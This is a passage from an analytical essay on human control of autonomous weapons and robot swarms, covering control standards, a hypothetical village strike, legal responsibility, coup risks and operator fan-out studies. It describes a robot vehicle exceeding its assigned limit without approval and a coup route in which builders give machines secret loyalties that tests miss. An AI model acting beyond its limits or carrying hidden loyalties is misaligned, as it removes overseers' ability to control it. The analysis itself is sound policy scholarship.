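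Tracking means that the behaviour of the whole system, people and machines together, changes when the morally relevant facts or the relevant human reasons change. They give the example of software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from those of huskies. It gave the right answers only because it was tracking snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs, so it would have classified a husky in snow as a wolf. A weapon could fail in the same way if the fighters in its training pictures usually stood beside pickup trucks. It might do well on every test and then shoot a farmer beside his truck. To satisfy the tracking condition, a designer has to show what the weapon would have done if the facts had been different, and a good score on familiar cases does not show that.

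Tracing means that one can follow an outcome back to at least one person who designed or used the system and who properly understood what it could do and their own responsibility for it. The usual example is a drunk driver. He may be unable to control the car when he crashes, but his responsibility traces back to his choice to drink when he knew he would drive. Similarly, a commander who cannot follow a ten-second firefight may still be responsible because he released the robots an hour earlier, provided he understood what they might do. If nobody understood what they might do, the condition fails, even if the commander signed the order.

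Under this theory, the reasons the robot tracks may be those of designers, programmers or legislators rather than the commander's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a system can be under meaningful human control and still pursue bad goals. The drones in Russell's film, which kill exactly the people they were sent to kill, might therefore be under control in this sense.

### Sharkey's five levels

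Sharkey worked out a standard of his own. In "Staying in the Loop", a book chapter of 2016, he ranks the ways in which people can supervise weapons:

1. A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
2. Software offers a list of targets and a person chooses which to attack.
3. Software selects a target and a person must approve it before the attack.
4. Software selects a target and a person has a limited time to veto the attack.
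5. Software selects a target and attacks without any human involvement.

Levels two and three both keep a human in the loop. At level two, the person has to compare the targets and can decide to attack none of them. At level three, the software has already chosen, and the easiest response for a busy person is to agree.

Sharkey accepts the first level, and the second if the person has enough time and information to deliberate. He rejects the third because experiments have found automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough. He rejects the fourth because a deadline makes that bias worse, and the fifth because no human is in control. Ideally, he thinks, the person should know what is happening in the target area at the time of the attack, notice anything that has changed since the planning, think about whether the attack is necessary and whom it might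 harm, and be able to call it off quickly. Verbruggen, citing him, warns that operators may otherwise work on "mental autopilot" and overlook ambiguity, doubt and conflicting evidence.

This is close to what Article 36 and Roff and Moyes ask for, so Sharkey agrees with them on the aim. But he doubts that a large robot team could meet it, because someone who cannot keep up with a swarm has no time for the deliberation that the first two levels require. UNIDIR reports that ICRAC cites the difficulty of establishing meaningful human control as one reason for a ban.

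### Three arrangements at the edge of a village

A hypothetical case shows where the accounts differ. A commander is lying behind an earth bank 600 metres from a village of thirty families. He has four armed ground robots and an unarmed scouting drone. The drone has just filmed eight men carrying a mortar into a walled farmyard at the edge of the village, and the robots have surrounded the farmyard.

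The commander could keep the guns locked until he approves each strike. He could let a robot announce its target and fire after ten seconds unless he stops it. Or he could approve the whole attack in advance, allowing the robots to fire at armed men inside the farmyard for the next ten minutes. None of the papers discusses this village, so the verdicts in the table are inferred from their general requirements.

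| Account | Approval of each strike | Ten-second veto | Approval in advance within limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Yes, if he knows why the software proposed the target | No, because he takes no positive action | Only if it amounts to one attack |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Yes, if his decision is informed and conscious | Only if he could judge the attacks lawful beforehand | Yes, with tested robots, training and tight limits |
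| Roff and Moyes | Yes, unless he approves by reflex | Probably not, because ten seconds is too short | Yes, if the robots are predictable and he can intervene |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Only if he can see and respond to the facts that matter | Only if the robots themselves respond to those facts | Only if the robots themselves respond to those facts |
| Sharkey | Yes, if he deliberates and chooses the target himself | No | No |

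Requiring the commander to approve each strike seems the safest option, but its safety depends heavily on what the screen shows. Suppose a robot detects a man at the gate with something long in his hands. One screen might show the man, the drone's view of the lane behind him and why the software picked him out, and the robot would wait while the commander looked. Another might show only the word "hostile" and a green button. Every account would reject the second screen, although the commander is formally in the loop in both cases.

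Even the better screen can mislead him. If the software crops the picture to the man, the commander may decide without seeing the child behind the gate. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, makes a similar point about drone swarms in disaster response. What operators see has already been filtered, scored and ranked, and they may remain formally responsible but lose the practical means to interrupt or disagree. Longo also warns that organisations tend to turn principles such as meaningful human control into logs and checklists, which may record human control without ensuring it.

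Sharkey would also object to the better screen if the software proposed one man and asked for a yes or no, since this is his third level. The designers could meet part of his objection by having the software mark everyone in view who might be a fighter and letting the commander choose, though this would take longer.

If the commander has ten seconds to veto a shot and needs eight to judge a picture, he can deal with one report in time. If two robots report at once, he has two seconds left for the second picture. The robot will also fire if the radio fails, or if he is wounded or looking the other way. Under a rule of prior approval, the gun would stay locked in each of these cases.

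A ship's crew may accept that risk when a missile is coming in. Horowitz and Scharre's approach allows this, because the crew can make an informed decision when they switch the system on. The commander at the village knows much less about what the robots will meet in the next ten minutes. Roff and Moyes argue that someone who presses a button without awareness is not exercising control, and the same seems true of someone who lacks awareness and fails to press one.

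Accounts of human control disagree most about whether approval in advance is enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven report that lawyers and ethicists dispute this. Roorda argues that NATO's existing targeting procedures can preserve meaningful human control through correct planning, while O'Connell and Asaro insist that an operator must take a "near-time decision" to start each individual attack.

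The commander's limits protect civilians in different ways. The limit on area keeps the robots from firing into the lane, and the limit on time makes them act while the drone's film is still recent. A clock and a position sensor can enforce these two limits fairly simply. The limit to armed men is much weaker, because it depends on the software recognising them, which Sharkey doubts it can do. It also does not protect a man who holds his rifle over his head to surrender, because he is still armed.

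The ten minutes in the farmyard could count as a single attack on several targets under Article 36's test. Permission to hunt armed men throughout the village for six hours could not, because each encounter would need fresh thought. Article 36 gives no figure for where one attack ends and the next begins, so an army that wanted more freedom could define a single attack more broadly.

It also matters who writes the limits. Verbruggen compares two American air-defence systems. Before a mission with Aegis, which protects ships, commanders write their own rules for how the crew may use it, and a person must insert a physical key before a missile can fire. Operators of the land-based Patriot choose from a menu of ready-made modes. Some people therefore argue that Aegis carries out the commander's intentions, while Patriot carries out those of its designers and testers. If the village commander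 can only pick a mode called "urban", he may not know what he has approved.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven are the most flexible about where the human decision is made, but they require the most of the machine. If nobody approves the individual shots, the robots themselves must respond to the surrendering man and to the child who walks into the yard. Horowitz and Scharre could rely more on the commander's knowledge of the yard and on the short time allowed. If Sharkey is right about the limits of software, the Delft theory would in practice also rule out this arrangement wherever civilians might appear.

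In *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Devitt (2021) compares control to archery. A novice wants to hit the target but cannot guide the arrow there, while a skilled archer senses the wind and waits for a lull. Even the skilled archer has less control the longer the arrow is in the air. Devitt then asks whether it would be better if a weapon could abort its mission when a child walked into the targeted building, and she thinks preventing the harm seems just.

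The village commander could have this benefit and still approve each strike himself if the software were allowed to cancel strikes but not to start them. A mistaken cancellation might let a fighter escape or leave soldiers under mortar fire, but it would not cause an unapproved attack.

### What a person controls in a swarm

The four robots at the village might also work as a swarm. Verbruggen reviewed the engineering research on how people might control swarms and found that swarms without a central planner are the hardest to control. In some of these, the robots vote or bid for tasks. In others, each robot responds only to its neighbours and its surroundings, and a pattern emerges, as in a flock of birds.

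Suppose each robot at the village follows three rules: keep the farmyard in sight, stay fifty metres from the nearest robot, and move towards people who are moving. When the shooting starts, several families run down the lane beside the yard. The robots close in and spread out along the lane, leaving the families with guns in front and behind. The commander might cut off the civilians' way out like this while approving only lawful shots, even though no robot is programmed to trap anyone.

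Engineers can check that each robot meets its specification, but Verbruggen explains that this does not validate the group's behaviour. Mathematical models of the whole swarm often fail in practice because signals arrive at different times, no robot has complete information, and programmers add some randomness so that the robots do not all act alike. The number of possible interactions grows exponentially with the size of the swarm, so engineers struggle to reproduce errors. Some researchers think it might be difficult to abort a mission once a swarm behaves dangerously. Verbruggen does not consider the problem insoluble in principle.

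Some safeguards work even when no one can predict how the group will behave. If every robot's gun stays locked until the commander releases it, no robot can fire without him, whatever formation the swarm takes. Engineers can test such a lock one robot at a time, but they can't test that way whether the robots will surround a family, or whether four individually acceptable bursts of fire will together do excessive harm to one house. Approving each strike therefore protects distinction better than it protects proportionality, unless the commander can also see what the other robots are doing.

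Verbruggen describes four ways for an operator to steer a swarm. The first is to switch between ready-made behaviours, which the US Naval Postgraduate School was collecting in "playbooks". She expected this method to be the most common in battle. The second is to change a setting such as the distance between robots, though developers mostly do this beforehand because the results are hard to predict. The third is to steer one robot and let the others respond to it. The fourth is to change what the robots sense, for instance by adding virtual beacons that attract them or simulated predators that they avoid.

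Much of this control is indirect. The operator changes something about the robots or their surroundings, which changes how the group behaves. Programmers usually develop even the ready-made behaviours through long trial and error, adjusting the settings until the group does what they want. A commander who selects "surround" from a playbook gets a pattern that worked in those trials, but it may fail in his village if conditions there are different.

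Timing makes control harder because a swarm needs time to rearrange itself, and repeated orders to gather can break up a group that is already partly scattered. Researchers call it "neglect benevolence" when an operator does better to wait before giving another order. Waiting is a problem for a commander who has just seen families in the lane and has a legal duty to act. He needs a separate order that locks all the guns at once, without the robots having to find a new formation. Even this order has to reach them, and Verbruggen warns that the environment and the technology often prevent reliable communication with every member of a swarm.

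She distinguishes the freedom a person gives the swarm from the freedom each robot has within it. People might choose every target while the robots worked out how to attack it. This would satisfy a rule about target selection, but the method of attack also affects who gets hurt. Attacking the mortar from the lane puts different people at risk than attacking it across the fields does.

Verbruggen wrote in 2019, when she thought operational military swarms were still a few decades away and engineers had tested most swarms only in simulations or laboratories. Her warnings also apply less to a team of four than to a swarm of hundreds. An army could make the four robots' behaviour easier to predict by giving them a central planner, but the team would then depend on the planner surviving.

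### Command instead of control

Some military researchers think control is the wrong thing to ask for. *Meaningful Human Command*, by Adam Hepworth and three colleagues in Australia, starts from "mission command", in which a superior states the purpose, desired result and limits of an operation, and subordinates decide how to carry it out. Many Western armies say they work this way. Hepworth and his colleagues want commanders to treat robots similarly. Kate Devitt had used the phrase "meaningful human command" in 2023 for a different scheme, based on instructions a commander writes in advance.

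Critics of close control argue that it depends on a radio link that an enemy can jam, and that it gives up the speed for which armies want autonomous machines. They also think it fits poorly with how armies work, because officers already delegate decisions and remain responsible for them.

Their example is an unarmed robot vehicle that carries an unconscious soldier to a field hospital. The commander chooses a partly hidden route and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed. It must report back with a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time. A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the only suitable detour adds 7 per cent. The vehicle is in a radio dead zone, so it sends a message and takes the detour without waiting for a reply. The commander learns of this partway through and approves it. The soldier reaches the surgeons, and the authors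 present the vehicle's decision as mission command working properly.

One objection is that this lowers the standard. Article 36 said in 2013 that setting the limits of a mission was not enough control, and in the example the vehicle exceeds even the limit it was given. The authors concede that the mutual trust on which mission command relies does not apply to machines, since a robot does not trust its commander even if he has confidence in it. They also accept that nobody may be able to predict what a robot will do in every circumstance.

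Their case against control depends partly on their definition of meaningful human control, which requires an operator to oversee the system directly and be able to intervene. This fits Roff and Moyes's account fairly well, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not require it. The commander who approves ten minutes of fire in the farmyard has already delegated a good deal, and some accounts of control would allow that delegation.

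The difference matters most when a robot reaches one of its limits and cannot contact anyone. It made sense for the ambulance to take the detour, because waiting might have killed the patient. An armed robot at the village might face the same choice if the mortar crew slipped out of the yard and set up among the houses while the radio was down. If the robot put the commander's purpose first, it would follow the crew and fire among the houses, and his approval a minute later would not help anyone it had hit. The authors say that robots should act only within certified bounds, so an army could treat the farmyard wall as a limit that no purpose overrides, but this would be hard to distinguish from approving the attack in advance.

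## Responsibility and refusal when one person commands the team

Suppose the robot at the village follows the mortar crew in among the houses and kills a family. The commander did not order the shot and, with the radio down, could not have stopped it. Armies tend to say he is responsible anyway, because he gave the team its task. But a court might be unable to convict him, and a conviction might be unfair. A commander who wants to kill civilians poses a different problem, because robots will not refuse his orders unless someone has built them to.

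### Sparrow's responsibility gap

The philosopher Rob Sparrow, who later co-founded ICRAC, described the first problem in *Killer Robots* (2007), an article prompted by Future Combat Systems. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have surrendered. The aircraft has not malfunctioned. It had reasons for the bombing, but none that could justify the killing. Prosecutors would charge a human pilot with a war crime, and Sparrow asks whom they should charge when the aircraft made the decision.

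Sparrow considers whether the designers, the officer who ordered the weapon's use or the machine itself could be held responsible, and rejects all three. He argues that the designers cannot fairly answer for each choice made by a machine they built to choose for itself, that the officer did not choose the target, and that the machine, which did, cannot be punished. Sparrow also holds that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, and he concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

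An army could simply declare the officer responsible. Sparrow objects that officers would then sometimes be "held entirely responsible for actions over which they had no control". Danaher (2017), in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, calls the passage containing this objection the classic statement of the argument.

This objection is strongest against a machine whose behaviour nobody could have predicted. A robot that shoots a farmer because he is standing beside a truck has made no choice in Sparrow's sense, and a tester who never tried it on farmers may well be at fault. His premise about just wars is also open to doubt. Shells with faulty fuses sometimes kill civilians although nobody was careless, and few people conclude that artillery is unethical. Sparrow can treat the robot differently only if its choice makes a moral difference, which is easier to believe of the robots he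 imagined than of the ones armies have.

In Sharkey's version of the problem, responsibility could fall on anyone in a long chain that runs from the manufacturer and the programmer through the defence department and the generals to the operator, and each of them can blame someone else. Marcus Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, replies that the chain of command can resolve this, because a military hierarchy already divides responsibility among its members.

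Schulzke's reply is reasonable for an army as a whole, but a robot team has fewer people at the bottom of the chain of command. If a platoon of thirty kills a family, investigators can question the soldiers who fired, the sergeant and the lieutenant, and compare what each of them knew. When one soldier commands thirty robots, investigators can question only that soldier about the killing itself, because everyone else who contributed probably did so from an office months earlier.

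### What a prosecutor would have to prove

The simplest charge treats the robots as a weapon and the commander as the person who used it, so the court need not ask what the robots intended. An attack is indiscriminate under the 1977 Protocol if the attacker does not aim it at a specific military target, or if he uses a weapon that he cannot aim at one or whose effects he cannot limit as the law requires. A commander who knows that his robots cannot tell farmers from fighters, and sends them into a populated village with permission to fire, has launched such an attack himself.

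A court trying the commander would have to ask what he knew. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, an indiscriminate attack is a grave breach, the most serious kind of violation, only if the attacker acts wilfully and knows that the attack will cause excessive civilian harm. The Red Cross commentary on the Protocol interprets "wilfully" to include recklessness, which means consciously accepting a risk, but not ordinary carelessness. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia followed this interpretation when it tried Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the forces around Sarajevo. It accepted that recklessness was enough for the crime of attacking civilians and that an indiscriminate attack could count as an attack on civilians. The International Criminal Court's statute generally requires intent and knowledge, which the court's judges have tended to read as excluding recklessness.

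A commander who had read in a test report that the robots often shot at farmers, and who hoped they would not do so this time, might be guilty by the Yugoslav tribunal's standard but escape conviction at the International Criminal Court. A commander who never opened the report would be careless, and would probably escape conviction under either court's standard. The more robots a commander has, the less he knows about what each one faces, so the harder it is to prove that he knew civilians were in danger.

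Command responsibility applies to a superior who has effective control over subordinates, knows or has reason to know that they are committing crimes or are about to, and fails to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. It does not cover harm done by robots, because a robot has no intent and so cannot commit a crime. Courts or states could extend the law, for instance by requiring a commander to withdraw robots that he should have known were dangerous.

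The doctrine still works when there are people between the commander and the robots, but not for a soldier who commands only machines. If a captain keeps sending robots recklessly into villages and his colonel does nothing, a prosecutor can pursue the colonel for the captain's crimes.

The responsibility gap is smaller for states. A state is responsible for what its armed forces do and owes compensation when they break the rules of war, so nobody has to find a guilty individual first. A victim's family might still get nothing, because foreign governments are usually immune from suits in other countries' courts, and not every mistaken killing is a breach. A payment from the treasury would also give the next commander little personal reason to be careful.

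### Where the human decision sits in a swarm

*Whose Decision Was It?* (2026), by Burak Oktenli, examines the problem through the war in Ukraine. It was published by the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at West Point. Oktenli opens with Operation Spider's Web, in which each drone reportedly had its own pilot, and asks who would be responsible for the result if software took over more of the pilots' work. He argues that the law already covers swarms but depends on a foreseeable human decision, which designers are removing.

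Oktenli cites four difficulties that Vincent Boulanin of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, identified in 2022. Lawyers have not settled how the rules apply to autonomous weapons. Unpredictable software complicates old disputes about fault. So many people contribute to a system that no one's contribution stands out. And a commander may be unable to foresee what the system will do when he commits to using it. Oktenli considers only the last difficulty even partly an engineering problem.

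Oktenli compares three ways of building a swarm. In some small teams, the drones attack only when each one's own threshold for a target is met. He thinks responsibility is easy to trace here, and says Ukrainian teams early in the war worked roughly this way, with explicit human confirmations on record. But that depends on the confirmations. If four drones each reached their threshold and nobody confirmed anything, investigators would have only four sensor readings, with no human decision to trace.

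A larger swarm may succeed as long as enough of its drones get through. Suppose forty drones set out to destroy a fuel depot and six of them hit the flats next door. No single drone's record would show whether the whole attack was lawful, and perhaps nobody made any decision about the flats. Investigators would need a record of how the group behaved.

In some swarms, one drone leads and the rest follow. Analysts often describe Russian long-range strikes this way. This makes it easy to tell where a decision was made, but an enemy who deceives the leader also misleads every drone following it. Whoever set the leader's parameters can take responsibility for the result only if they understood what the followers would do.

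Oktenli wants the lawyers who review new weapons under the 1977 Protocol to establish where a person exercises judgement in each of a swarm's modes before the swarm flies, because "a commander cannot retroactively locate a human decision that the architecture never required". This is sensible advice and would take little effort to follow. His evidence for the scale of the problem is weaker, since he gives no example of a swarm that killed civilians or of a court that tried to assign the blame.

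### The moral crumple zone

In a 2019 article, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zones" to describe how the nearest human takes the blame when an automated system that they could barely control fails. The term comes from the front of a car, which folds up in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human's blame similarly protects the system's reputation.

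One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, who then had to fly by hand, stalled the aircraft. The pilots made mistakes, but Elish argues that accounts which blame only them overlook the role of automation. They were out of practice because they relied on it, and they had to take over just when the speed sensors failed.

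The commander of a robot team is especially likely to be blamed for faults in the software's design. He is the only person at the scene, his name is on the order, and the log records every button he presses but not the meeting at which a designer chose the threshold. Suppose he approves 300 targets in a day and one of them is a farmer. Investigators find his approval, write "operator error" and retrain him. Blaming him leaves the software unchanged, so the next commander gets the same prompt and other civilians are put in danger.

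Kate Devitt applies Elish's idea to soldiers in a chapter that shares its main title, *Meaningful Human Command*, with the paper by Hepworth and his colleagues. She adds the "cooked apple" to two familiar types, the "bad apple", who knows the rules and breaks them, and the "mad apple", who has lost the ability to judge. A cooked apple is a sane soldier whose part in a decision has shrunk so far that he can no longer understand the situation or act on it. Devitt thinks he is not responsible for the outcome. She also expects people who cannot keep up with fast machines to avoid intervening for fear of blame, even when things are going badly. A commander can say he trusted the system if he lets his robots continue, but everyone can see his decision if he stops them and loses the farmyard.

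Still, a commander cannot excuse every software error by claiming to be a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for a failure he had little control over. If he asked for thirty robots when he knew that he could follow only ten, he is responsible because of that choice, just as a drunk driver is responsible for a crash because he chose to drink. If the army gave him thirty over his objections, the responsibility belongs to whoever set the number.

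### Advance control directives

Devitt's remedy is to make the decision earlier, when the commander has time to think. Her model is the document in which a patient states which treatments they would accept if they became unable to decide. An "advance control directive" would similarly tell robots what they may do when nobody can reach them or keep up with them. She lays out the process as a long comparison with ordinary command, which comes down to roughly five steps:

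1. The commander brings together lawyers, engineers, simulation specialists and people with operational experience.
2. They run the robots through many simulated missions, slowing down the fast ones and speeding up the slow ones so that people can follow each decision.
3. They settle what the robots may do, under which conditions, and what they must not do.
4. They check in simulation that the robots receive and carry out these orders correctly, and the commander signs the directive.
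5. During the mission the robots compare what they detect with the scenarios in the directive, act within it, and report to the commander once contact resumes.

The document would describe the robots' abilities and weaknesses, the expected terrain and weather, the authorized missions, the legal rules, and the commander's goals and attitude to risk. It would also state which functions the manufacturer is responsible for and which the commander is. This last entry may be the most useful because it would settle responsibility for part of Sharkey's long chain before anyone died.

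Devitt acknowledges the weakness of her model. Doctors have used advance directives since the 1970s, but there is extensive evidence that the documents make little difference to the outcomes that matter, because a patient's condition changes quickly and in ways the documents don't cover. She says armies should take this seriously, but adds that robots, unlike patients, can be limited to a few functions and cannot change their minds about the agreement. These differences help somewhat, but a robot out of radio contact may not notice, as a doctor at the bedside can, that a directive no longer fits the case.

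A directive also depends on the robots recognising the situations it describes. Devitt gives the example of a sensor that identifies an enemy truck with 95 per cent confidence when the object is actually cardboard wheels, or another vehicle in fog. A robot with permission to destroy trucks would then follow its orders exactly and still hit the wrong target.

The signature means little if the commander does not understand what he is signing. In medicine, misleading or insufficient information can undermine a patient's directive, and Devitt says the same should apply to a commander who was given only some of the facts. An army that handed him a finished directive an hour before the mission would still create a moral crumple zone, even with his signature. Devitt does not endorse any particular weapon. Her least controversial examples are robots that search for trapped miners, torpedoes sent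 to disable a ship, and defences against cyberattack, all simpler cases than a mission in a village.

Devitt also asks whether one commander can reasonably answer for a whole fleet, or whether the team that wrote the directive should share responsibility. Australia was considering a law that would make the company behind self-driving software liable while the software drives. She thinks war is different, because force is a political act and other countries need to see which people are responsible for it. This is a good reason for an army to name a responsible commander, but it does not show that he deserves blame for a programmer's mistake. A state can still punish the programmer or the tester for their own part.

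### When nobody else has to agree

All this assumes that the commander wants to obey the law. In March 1968 American troops killed hundreds of villagers at My Lai in Vietnam. Most of the soldiers obeyed their orders, but a few refused to fire, and a helicopter pilot, Hugh Thompson, landed between the troops and some of the villagers and got several of them out. Soldiers have a duty to refuse manifestly unlawful orders, but they are an unreliable safeguard. Even so, an officer who plans a massacre with human troops needs many people to take part and many more to keep quiet, and he cannot be sure that they will. An officer with a robot team might not need anyone else to take part or keep quiet.

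The best-known recent warning comes from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, an AI company that supplies the US military. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he writes that autocracies have so far needed people to carry out their orders, and that people often have limits to how inhumane they will be. His main fear about autonomous weapons is that there will be too few "fingers on the button", so that one person or a handful could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He also worries that democratic governments might turn such an army on their own citizens. In March, Business Today's *Misused AI could let a single leader control a 10-million-drone army* (2026) reported him making the same point about an army of that size.

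Amodei's warning concerns millions or billions of drones controlled by AI far more powerful than today's, so it does not apply directly to a soldier with four robots, who has comrades nearby and superiors who can arrest him. Amodei calls for great caution and for oversight, possibly involving branches of government other than the executive, rather than a ban. He thinks drones have been key to Ukraine's defence and notes that most of those used there are not fully autonomous.

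People who seize power have always needed others to help them, or at least to stand aside. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written for the research group Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI able to replace soldiers and officials would remove this check. They describe three routes to a coup. A head of state could deploy machines that are openly loyal to him alone. Someone involved in building the machines could give them a secret loyalty that tests fail to find. Or a small group could have exclusive access to abilities that nobody else can match. Their argument is a forecast and depends on capable machines replacing a large part of the armed forces.

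Even in an ordinary robot platoon, putting more robots under each commander leaves fewer people who can refuse an order. In Russell's example, each of the 10,000 operators might refuse. If each soldier instead commanded four robots, there would be 2,500 such people, and if each commanded a hundred, only 100. A would-be dictator could probably find 100 loyal officers. Saving manpower this way therefore removes possible refusals, even if a human approves every shot and the robots never mistake a civilian for a fighter.

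Promises to keep a human involved do not address this, because a drone army that obeyed a single general would have human involvement. In February 2026, during a dispute with Anthropic over how the military could use its AI, the Pentagon's spokesman said the department did not want "autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement", according to Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026).

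### Two keys, a log and a machine that refuses

One safeguard is to require more than one person's agreement, as the United States does for launching its land-based nuclear missiles. A second approval for every shot would use up much of the manpower that robots save, but an army could require it for rarer decisions, such as unlocking the guns, moving the robots to a new area or using them inside the country. The second person should not owe their job to the first. Requiring two people to agree protects better against a commander who intends murder than against one who makes a mistake, because two officers looking at the same cropped picture will tend to make the same mistake. The second person should therefore also see separate evidence.

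Some proposed rules restrain the machine more than the person. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* reports that in April 2026 the chair of the UN expert talks on autonomous weapons asked states to keep these weapons under "a responsible chain of command and control" and within a defined perimeter. The chair also asked states to ensure that the weapons cannot significantly change their own mission limits and can be switched off in time. A perimeter can keep a robot out of a village, but a commander can also draw one around a crowd.

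Logs help investigators afterwards, but they cannot help people who have already been killed. Oktenli wants tamper-evident records that show whether the sensors agreed, the probability the system assigned to its conclusion, what led to that conclusion, and whether it switched back and forth. He warns that these records cannot show whether the system's picture of the world was true. If an enemy fed a swarm slightly false data for weeks, the record would still look orderly. A log deters a criminal commander only if he can't delete it and someone he does not control reads it.

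The third proposal is to restore refusal by building it into the machines. Arkin's software check was an early version, and Davidson and his co-authors want military AI that obeys the law and will not help with a coup. A robot could fairly easily refuse to fire at a hospital whose coordinates are on a protected list. Refusing a commander who describes a crowd of protesters as armed insurgents would be much harder, because the robot would have to detect the lie, which a soldier in the street might do by recognising his neighbours.

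Anyone who can update the software can also remove the robots' ability to refuse orders, so updates also need approval from two people. Robots will sometimes refuse lawful orders, perhaps while the soldiers beside them are under fire, and commanders will want an override for those moments. If one person holds that override, he can also use it to make the robots act against protesters.

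## How many robots one person can supervise

Before anyone blames a commander for taking thirty robots, somebody has to know how many he can follow. Engineers call the number of robots that one person can manage at once fan-out, and they have been measuring it since the early 2000s, mostly with volunteers at computer screens.

### The fan-out formula

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start from how long a person can ignore a robot. Their example is a simple machine that drives in a given direction until it meets a tree or a rock, then stops and waits. Its neglect time is how long it does acceptable work with nobody attending to it. Its interaction time is how long it then needs a person before it can carry on alone. Together they give the formula:

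fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose a robot patrols well for 300 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of help. During those 300 seconds, the operator can help ten other robots for 30 seconds each, so he can manage 11 robots in total (300/30 + 1). A robot that needs constant steering has a neglect time of almost zero and a fan-out of one, which is consistent with Sharkey's point about steering.

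A longer neglect time does not always help. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that takes its orders as statements in formal logic. It might run alone for a long time, but its operator would spend so long writing the orders that he would gain nothing. Slowing a robot down also lengthens its neglect time, because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle, but the whole job usually takes longer too. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) uses neglect time to work out how much time a robot and its controls leave the operator for other robots.

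### Early experiments

Experiments from before 2025 are out of date on what robots can do, but they are still useful on what limits the people supervising them. For *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood held races in 2004 in which eight people at identical workstations searched simulated mazes for ten targets. Each person had 18 robots, more than anyone could use. Olsen and Wood offered cash prizes to the fastest three because some earlier volunteers had taken their pay without trying very hard. The table shows the average number of robots a person kept working.

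| Type of robot | Cluttered maze | More open maze | Cluttered maze, low-resolution screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives straight until something blocks it | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Bounces off obstacles | 2.9 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| Plans a path around nearby obstacles | 5.1 | 9.1 | 4.0 |

People could therefore keep between about one and about nine robots going, depending on the robot, the maze and the screen. A claim about how many robots one soldier can manage means little without details of the robots and the task. Speed also mattered. When Olsen and Wood tripled the speed of the simplest robot, fan-out fell from 2.5 to 0.9, so people could not keep even one moving all the time.

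The researchers first tried to measure neglect time without a user, by putting a robot at a random spot and timing how long it ran. The figures were too high. Real users stepped in early when they saw dead ends coming, and they often gave the robots only short errands because they did not trust them with long ones. Users would probably trust robots even less outside a simulation, because real robots can crash.

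Olsen and Wood also divided interaction time into four parts: looking over all the robots and picking one, recalling what it was doing, solving its problem, and giving the command. The first two parts take longer as the team grows. A planner who times a soldier with one robot and extrapolates to ten will therefore overestimate what the soldier can handle.

### Robots that wait

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, used a more military task. Twelve people, nine of them serving officers or members of a university officer-training corps, each supervised four simulated drones attacking air defences. The drones followed planned routes, which the operators changed when something unexpected happened. In three of the four versions of the software, the operators also armed and fired the weapons.

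Cummings and Mitchell's objection to the formula was that it leaves out waiting. A drone may need help while the operator is busy with another one, or he may not have noticed that it needs help. They added this time to the bottom of the fraction:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each patrol robot in the earlier example waits 30 seconds before the operator turns to it, he can manage six robots (300/60 + 1) instead of 11.

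In the experiment, operators' failure to notice problems caused 63 per cent of all waiting in the easier sessions and 72 per cent in the harder ones. They left a drone circling because they had forgotten to fire, or let one fly into a danger area. Once Cummings and Mitchell included waiting, their estimates of how many drones a person could control fell by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the software.

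The 36 per cent drop came from the most automated version, which put the human "on the loop": the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. The operators had less to do but still lost track of drones. Another version warned them of upcoming busy periods and suggested how to spread out the work. This backfired because they kept trying to perfect the schedule and paid less attention to the aircraft. Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough, but the finding that people overlook robots that need their attention is plausible and matters a good deal when the robots are armed.

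### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Robots can now run alone for much longer, but recent work suggests that this raises the number one person can manage by less than the old formula predicts. Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, tested the two most common versions of the formula and found that both overestimated what people achieved. Their new model splits neglect time into how long the robot can manage alone and how long the person thinks it can. *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025) reports that this model also predicted better in a different task.

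Suppose the patrol robot can work alone for 300 seconds but its commander trusts it for only 90. He will interrupt it early and, at 30 seconds per interruption, supervise about four robots (90/30 + 1). If he trusts it for 600 seconds, it may spend half of that time stuck. A better robot therefore helps only if the commander learns how long he can leave it alone, which is hard when that time changes with the terrain and the weather.

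*FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) is the most informative recent experiment on fleet size, though it tested only six people, all experienced drone pilots. They wore a headset that showed a miniature city with the drones flying over it. They supervised fleets of 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones that inspected buildings for seven minutes, and dealt with lost GPS signals and near collisions. Three times in each session, the researchers froze the simulation, hid the display and asked questions such as how many drones had stopped and why.

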